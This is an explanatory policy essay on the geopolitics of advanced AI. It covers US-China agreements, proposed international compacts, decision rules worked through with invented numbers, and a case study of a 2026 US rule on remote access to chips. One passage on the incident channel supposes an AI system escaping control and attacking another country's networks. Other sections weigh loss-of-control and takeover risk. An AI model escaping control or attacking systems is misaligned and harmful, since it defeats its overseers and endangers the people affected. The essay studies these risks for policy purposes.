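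The project would also need American chips. Japan's Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still cut off its supply. Talent may be less of an obstacle, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people born elsewhere who already work for American companies and might not want to leave.

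If the project did reach the frontier, it might make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams are fully informed and enmity is at its maximum, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. A project that refused to cut corners on safety wouldn't fit that model, but its members might lose patience with caution if they kept falling behind.

Brookings recommends a less ambitious plan. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the supplier. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so competing on price would fail. The three would still use American models and Chinese open-weight ones, but make sure they could switch. This would make it harder for the United States or China to use AI to coerce the others, though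 it wouldn't stop either from building something dangerous. The plan also doesn't depend on outcompeting companies with 20 times the money.

### Could the two leaders agree on limits?

Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would fail. If both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one, they would also see that a few months' lead could be decisive, and each would be tempted to break it first. He wants the democracies to build a healthy lead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear weapons.

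Whether he is right depends on how long a breakout would take compared with how long it would take to detect. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage and inspectors would notice it after two. The other side then has ten months to restart its own work or threaten a response, so cheating looks unattractive. If an intelligence explosion shortened the 12 months to three, only one month would be left. Limits should therefore be easier to maintain if countries agree on them before AI has greatly accelerated its own development. Better tracking of chips would also help inspectors detect a breakout sooner.

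The nuclear example also suggests a different lesson from the one Aschenbrenner draws. The United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, long after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. It didn't impose the treaty from a position of dominance. The United States and China might share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, or in preventing either country from losing control of its own AI.

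### What have governments agreed so far?

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the technology "super intelligence" at Trump's insistence. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

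An incident channel could prevent a war started by a misunderstanding. If an American AI system escaped control and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered the attack, though Beijing would have to believe it. But the agreement doesn't limit what either country may build or provide for inspections, so it doesn't address the commitment problem. Trump ruled out going further. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up its AI to China while it was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, well above most estimates from people who measure it.

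Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean a general who studies the evidence for an hour or an officer who presses a button when prompted by a computer, and neither country has a way to check what the other does.

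Bessent also said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected to those rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi still called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

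On 30 November, the British prime minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so it could bring the two leading countries together with many of those that now have to choose between them.

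The proposal doesn't limit how powerful AI may become, and Trump would probably reject a limit. Disclosure might still be a good place to start. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it wouldn't require a country to give up its own programme first. A country could report accidents and admit independent testers, and its rivals would learn whether it keeps smaller promises before they have to rely on larger ones.

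## What should give way when the criteria conflict?

A policy that helps with one of the four criteria often does damage on another. Four conflicts come up most often:

- A wide lead may give the leader time to make AI safe, but it may also convince rivals that they will soon be unable to defend themselves. The faster the gap grows, the stronger their reason to act early.
- Withholding technology protects a lead but slows shared prosperity. The chips that could train a military model could also run a hospital's records, and a government that blocks one use will block some of the other.
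- Publishing a model's weights spreads its benefits and makes it hard for any country to cut others off. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards.
- Merging a country's AI companies into one project could stop them racing each other. It would also put the strongest AI in very few hands.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four strategies on risks close to three of the criteria, and on the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious people. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control.

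| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International limits, leading to a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Choosing between a national project and private companies requires deciding how much each danger matters, because the project does better on misuse and worse on war and lock-in. Choosing a halt doesn't require this, since it is at least as good as every other strategy in all four columns. But the table has no column for prosperity, and Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would delay AI's benefits, perhaps by decades, and would be difficult to arrange. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would see a large, certain loss for a small, uncertain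 gain.

### What does publishing a model's weights cost?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block people who misuse the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 500 million users and one in ten million, or 50 people, would try to make a biological weapon. A service that stopped 98% of them would leave one, but all 50 would remain if the model were published and its safeguards removed. Barnett and Scher think the open release of highly capable models would drastically increase this danger. They doubt that "defensive acceleration", a proposal to invest heavily in technology that protects people from such attacks, would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

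The harm from publishing a model depends on what it adds to the abilities attackers already have. If open models are several months behind the frontier, defenders have that long to prepare. A software company can use a stronger private model to find and fix its own security flaws before attackers can find them with an open model. The delay helps much less with diseases, because a new vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

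This suggests publishing models by default and holding back those with dangerous abilities that defences can't yet handle. But one country can't enforce such a policy alone. If American companies kept a dangerous model private and a Chinese company published one just as capable, the world would face the danger anyway, and American companies would have lost customers to delay it by a few months.

### Four ways to decide

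The most familiar method is to add up expected losses. One multiplies the chance of each bad outcome by how bad it would be, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the lowest total. This makes people state their assumptions, and it counts small harms as well as large ones. Its main weakness is that the answer can depend on how severe people judge each outcome to be, and they have no neutral way to decide, for example, how many years of dictatorship are as bad as a war that kills a million people.

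Another approach puts irreversible harms first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The reasoning is that it would affect every later generation, so even slightly reducing its probability could outweigh a great benefit to people alive now. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

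Maxipok's main weakness is that it treats all OK outcomes as equally good, even though MacAskill worries that humanity could survive without flourishing. The rule also gives poverty and ordinary wars almost no weight unless they affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. A government that followed it strictly could ask living people to make huge sacrifices for a tiny, speculative reduction in risk.

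A government could instead set a minimum standard for every criterion and reject any option that fails one of them. This prevents a rich leading country from using higher incomes to excuse a serious risk of war. But the minimums are partly arbitrary, since an option with a 10% risk may pass while one with a 10.1% risk fails. Strict standards may also rule out every available option.

Planners who can't agree on the probabilities sometimes look for a policy that does tolerably under many assumptions. One version compares options by how far each could fall short of the best alternative under any of those assumptions. Such a policy may not be the best under anyone's assumptions, but few people will find it disastrous. However, someone has to choose which assumptions to test, and adding one extreme case can change the answer.

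### The same probabilities, different verdicts

The following numbers are invented. They compare a wide national lead with near parity between the two leading countries.

| Chance of | Wide lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | 4% | 3% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 12% |
| Lock-in | 10% | 4% |

If each disaster counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 4 + 8 + 10 = 22 under the lead and 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 under parity, so parity is better.

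Someone might think lock-in is less bad than war or loss of control, perhaps because even a very stable regime may eventually fall. If lock-in counts half as much, the expected loss is 4 + 8 + 5 = 17 for the lead and 3 + 12 + 2 = 17 for parity. If it counts for less than half, the lead has the lower expected loss.

The example has so far left out shared prosperity. Suppose the lead is also certain to delay useful technology reaching poorer countries, which counts as a loss of 2. If *w* is the weight on lock-in, the expected loss is now 14 + 10*w* for the lead and 15 + 4*w* for parity, and the two are equal when *w* is one sixth. A person who gives lock-in a weight of a quarter would have preferred the lead before this change, when its expected loss was 14.5 and parity's was 16. That person now prefers parity, because the lead's expected loss has risen to 16.5.

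Two people can therefore accept every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the lead is good. They may differ on how bad a lasting dictatorship is compared with losing control of AI, which more research on AI wouldn't settle, or they may use different decision rules.

| Rule | Wide lead | Near parity | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise irreversible harm, counting loss of control and lock-in | 18% | 16% | Parity |
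| Minimise irreversible harm, counting only loss of control | 8% | 12% | Lead |
| Allow no disaster a chance above 10% | Passes | Fails on loss of control | Lead |
| Minimise the worst mistake, for lock-in weights from 0 to 1 | 5 | 1 | Parity |

The first two rows use the same rule but give different answers because people disagree about whether a regime that might last 300 years is irreversible. The result in the third row is just as sensitive to where the limit is set, since lowering it from 10% to 9% makes both options fail.

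The last row includes the loss from unequal prosperity. If lock-in deserves full weight, choosing the lead adds 5 to the expected loss (24 instead of 19). If lock-in deserves no weight, choosing parity adds only 1 (15 instead of 14). Parity therefore looks like the cautious choice. But if planners also consider that parity might bring a 20% chance of losing control, choosing parity could add as much as 9, and the lead becomes the cautious choice.

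### Which facts drive each camp?

Real disputes are harder than this example because people also disagree about the probabilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. The paper isn't neutral about policy, since it ends by urging governments to coordinate before they agree on how serious the dangers are, but its classification helps separate factual disagreements from moral ones.

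| Question | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence likely soon? | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| Could a small lead become unbeatable? | Yes | Often yes, if anyone could control the AI | No |
| Can people keep control of it? | Yes | No, or not in time | Yes, because AI will not be powerful enough to take over |
| What matters most? | Who builds it first | Whether anyone builds it too soon | Jobs, the distribution of wealth, and manipulation |

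The invented example doesn't obviously support the wide lead that people who hold the dominance doctrine tend to want. If developers can certainly control their AI, the chance of losing control is zero under both the lead and parity. With full weight on lock-in and without the prosperity loss, the expected loss is then 14 under the lead and 7 under parity. Confidence in control makes the lead look worse because safety was its main advantage.

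A supporter of the dominance doctrine would reply that parity can't last, because an intelligence explosion would make even a small gap decisive, so the real alternative to an American lead is a Chinese one. This reply depends on a prediction about how AI research will accelerate. Someone who rejects the prediction has much less reason to prefer a wide lead, even if they dislike the Chinese government just as much.

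Amadori and colleagues add that superintelligence could make a coup easier inside the winning country, so a person who wants a democracy to win also needs to consider the risk that it will stop being a democracy.

Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely accept the same forecast of fast progress, but they expect people to lose control of the resulting AI. Suppose they put the chance of losing control at 80% under a national lead and 85% under parity. The lead would lower the risk by five percentage points, but a halt that cut it to 20% would do far more. They therefore tend to see the question of which country leads as a distraction.

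Under the replacement doctrine, AI changes the economy without ending humanity or the system of separate states. With loss of control and permanent lock-in close to zero, what remains in the invented example is a small difference in the risk of war and the loss of 2 from unequal prosperity, so parity wins by 3 to 6. Some people who hold this view still want their country to stay ahead, for the same reasons they would want a strong car industry.

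Others in the same camp worry a great deal about power. Amadori and colleagues describe Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's idea of the "intelligence curse". Rulers of some oil-rich states neglect education and civil liberties because their income comes from oil rather than workers. If AI did nearly all the work, rulers everywhere might have less reason to look after their people. Those who share this fear give lock-in a high weight without assuming that anyone builds a superintelligence.

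Many experts don't fit into a single camp. Amodei has argued that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which fits the dominance doctrine. But he has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by misuse or conflict, at 10 to 25%. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of estimates of extinction risk that range from 0% (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied the subject for decades). When estimates differ this much, changing the probabilities can matter more than changing the weights.

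### Judging a real policy: the chip rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they can't buy.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, or about 330 of its newer ones, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.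 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new official term for AI.) Splitting the work between sites doesn't necessarily avoid the licence requirement, because linked data centres count together, according to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if their shipments are reported. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence.

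Officials cite national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that rented chips could help a hostile country develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Its list does not include loss of control. Domestic politics also affected the timing. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm a scandal without antagonising Beijing too much. The scandal concerned chips that had allegedly reached China through a company in Singapore.

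#### What has it done to Chinese laboratories?

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times reports that an unnamed source told Reuters that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major models from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship model might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

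Suppose each new Moonshot model is equally close to the frontier when it comes out, and the company then falls one month further behind every month until its next release. Its average lag would exceed its release-day lag by three months if it released a model every six months, and by six months if it released one every 12. Doubling the interval therefore adds about three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a release.

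The effect on China as a whole should be smaller, because other companies rent less. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. Zhipu's next flagship model is late too, but one of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which were in place before the rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while a shortage of rented chips slows the huge training runs behind new ones.

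Chan expects the American lead to grow at first, but thinks the rule could later make Chinese companies less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Having to work around these restrictions may already be helping them. In late November, Zhipu released a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

#### Peace between great powers

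China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has strong leverage in critical minerals. When the United States extended other export restrictions in September 2025, China responded a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then backed down, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

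The rule probably raises the risk of war only slightly. A dispute over minerals is far less serious than war, and Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome two days after the announcement. A few extra months of lead are also not the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. Many such steps together could raise the risk more, because China would have less reason to expect that it could ever catch up.

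#### Safe development

The rule could make AI safer by giving American developers more time to be cautious and by delaying powerful open-weight models from companies with weaker safeguards. But it doesn't require American developers to use the time that way. The US government has refused to slow them down, so they may spend the extra months on further progress.

The same rule formally removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control came from a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, so little changes in practice. But a government worried mainly about dangerous models might have kept the control.

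The best safety argument for the rule, though officials don't emphasise it, may be that data centres now have to find out who owns their large customers. Any future agreement to limit dangerous training runs would need similar checks, but China is unlikely to trust a system that the United States built to restrain it.

#### No lock-in

By slowing Chinese companies, the rule may make it harder for Beijing to build AI that could keep a government in power permanently. It also gives Washington more control over everyone else. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes an adviser who expects trouble for telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Customers who rent from American cloud companies are less affected. Renting from an American company may therefore be the easiest option even for a government that wants to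 depend less on the United States.

The rule raises a smaller question about power inside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the bureau used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January, but the government acted before it became law. One disputed regulation doesn't threaten democracy, but one of the checks that prevent lock-in is that Congress decides how far the government's powers extend.

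#### Shared prosperity

Malaysia has built more AI data centres than its neighbours and has the most to lose. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that, in a worst case calculated by the bank CIMB, the rule would cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is small for an economy that recently grew by 5.5% a year. Some companies may even benefit. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the region now has more computing power than customers can use, which could make it cheaper to rent.

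The larger loss could fall on people in poorer countries who use free Chinese models, because those models will improve more slowly if their makers can't train new ones. Nobody seems to have estimated it.

#### Does the rule pass?

The rule probably adds a few months to the American lead for a year or two, but it probably also raises tension a little, increases dependence on American companies and slows progress in free models. None of these harms looks large enough for the rule to fail a reasonable minimum standard. But by an impartial standard, a longer lead isn't a benefit in itself, so the case for the rule depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

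Someone who holds the dominance doctrine will approve of the rule anyway because, in their view, a few months could decide who controls the future. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for protecting America's lead in the race for superintelligence. Someone who expects extinction will see little value in it unless it also leads to limits on American developers. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology will mostly see it as a trade barrier with a modest military benefit.

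The government can still improve the rule, because it will judge licence applications case by case. It could approve more computing power for Chinese companies that let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, or that keep the most dangerous weights private. Chinese companies would then have a reason to be careful, and people in poorer countries would keep more of the benefits of Chinese models. In return, the United States would give up part of its lead. VOA reports that some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027, so the bureau will soon have to decide what to require for a licence.
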